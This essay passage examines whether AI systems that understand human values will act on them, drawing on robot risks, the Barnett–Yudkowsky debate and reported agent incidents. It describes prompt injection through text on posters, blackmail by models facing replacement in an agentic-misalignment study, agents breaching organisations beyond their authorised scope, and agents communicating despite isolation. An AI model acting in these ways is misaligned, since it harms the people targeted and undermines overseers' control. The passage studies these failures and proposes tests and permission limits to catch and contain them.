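Alt and colleagues, who are starting a lab to study such risks, point out that the consequences are often irreversible. Robots are also harder to fix or shut down than software on a central server. If a company discovers a fault after selling robots to thousands of homes, it may have to visit each home. It could avoid this by keeping every robot connected to the internet, but that creates privacy and security risks.

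Senses also give attackers a way to manipulate a system. In trials with real robots, researchers placed malicious text on posters and bags, and the robots' models treated it as instructions. A camera that helps the kitchen robot find the right medicine box also lets it read any text someone has stuck on the fridge. Alt and colleagues add that safety training for text often carries over poorly to other kinds of input.

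Some of their worries are more speculative. A robot with access to its own hardware might remove its safeguards, and robots that can build other robots might be very hard to contain. They also mention that acting in the physical world might help a system develop general abilities. If so, a body might improve a machine's understanding, as advocates of embodiment hope, but also make it more capable of causing harm.

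### Does it matter that AI understands our values?

Software agents don't have bodies, but they can send emails, spend money and change files. They also provide the best evidence on whether a system that understands what people want will act on that understanding.

In 2023, the researcher Matthew Barnett started an influential debate about this with a post on the forum LessWrong. He argued that earlier writers on AI risk, including some at MIRI, had expected it to be very hard to specify human values in a form a machine could use. But GPT-4 could already judge everyday outcomes about as well as most people. It would probably have judged, for instance, that someone taking a tablet doesn't want a cup filled to the brim. Developers could use these judgements as a target for other systems. Barnett thought this part of the problem had turned out to be easier than expected, and that those writers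 should change their minds.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and others replied that they had always expected a very capable AI to understand human values. They thought the hard part was getting it to care about those values. Barnett had anticipated this reply. He argued that people now had something close to a usable specification of what they value, which they had lacked before. He wasn't claiming that his critics had doubted AI would understand people, or that understanding would make it care.

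Part of the disagreement is about what people said years earlier. A more important question is whether GPT-4's judgements would still be good if a powerful system searched for actions that GPT-4 would rate highly. Such a system might find actions that look good only because the description leaves out the harm, just as a photograph of a cake may not show that it contains nuts.

Barnett seems right that this was real progress. A robot that can use a language model to check whether people would mind something is better off than one that must learn everything by trial and error. But his critics are right that knowing what people would mind doesn't determine what a system will do. That was the point of the orthogonality thesis, and experiments can now test it on real systems.

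### Knowing and doing it anyway

In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 language models from several companies in a study of what it called *agentic misalignment*. Each model worked as an email agent at a fictional company. In some versions, the model found out that the company planned to replace it or that the company's new plans conflicted with the model's assigned goal. Models from every developer sometimes took harmful actions, including blackmail. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each used blackmail in 96% of runs.

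The models often wrote in their reasoning that the action was wrong. Telling them plainly not to do such things made the behavior less common but didn't stop it. So neither misunderstanding nor ignorance of the rules explains the behavior well, and the models' goals seem to have mattered more than their knowledge.

Some caution is needed, though, because the researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to achieve their goals, and Anthropic said that it hadn't seen this behaviour in real use. A model might also treat such a scenario as a story and play the villain. However, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of runs when it stated that the scenario was real and in only 6.5% when it stated that it was a test, which counts against this explanation. Still, the reasons a model writes down may not be what drives its behaviour.

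### Agents outside their limits

Many agents now have permission to do some things and not others, and an agent can be intelligent without knowing which. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that better reasoning doesn't determine what an agent is permitted to do with a tool, and that using a tool correctly doesn't show that the action was authorised. Robots have the same problem. According to *ARC* (2026), which proposes a system of rules for robots in use, ASIMOV-Agentic doesn't address what a particular robot is authorised to do at a particular site.

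In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating on cybersecurity tasks went beyond their authorised scope and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. This suggests that they were motivated by their score, because they went to great lengths for something related to it. It's less clear whether they recognised that they weren't allowed to do this.

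The same month, Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic had disclosed that its models breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests that people had set up incorrectly. Missing information is a more plausible explanation here, because an agent told to attack practice targets may have no reliable way to tell that it has reached a real one. But a careful person in the same position would stop at the first sign that something was wrong, so missing information may not fully explain the breaches.

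In September, The Next Web reported on a more controlled test by the UK's AI Security Institute. In a simulation with its cyber safeguards switched off, an early version of GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assigned scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. If the newer model understood its instructions at least as well, misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the increase, though it may have been better at completing such attacks. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

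Researchers could separate the explanations more clearly by asking an agent, before it starts, which targets are within its scope. If it answers incorrectly, it has misunderstood the scope. If it answers correctly but stops attacking a target once someone tells it the target is real, it lacked information. If it answers correctly, has the relevant facts and attacks anyway, the problem is probably motivation, or a failure to check its plan against what it knows.

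Few safety tests are designed to show whether systems that understand a situation act safely in it. *AgentAbstain* (2026) observes that most measure whether agents refuse harmful instructions, not whether they stop when a legitimate task becomes a problem partway through.

Engineers can limit what an agent is able to do, whatever the reason for its behaviour. A permission check that blocks a connection works much like the scanner that slows or stops a factory robot when a person gets too close, since neither depends on the machine understanding anything. But unlike a factory robot, an AI agent may look for ways around its limits. METR found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another.
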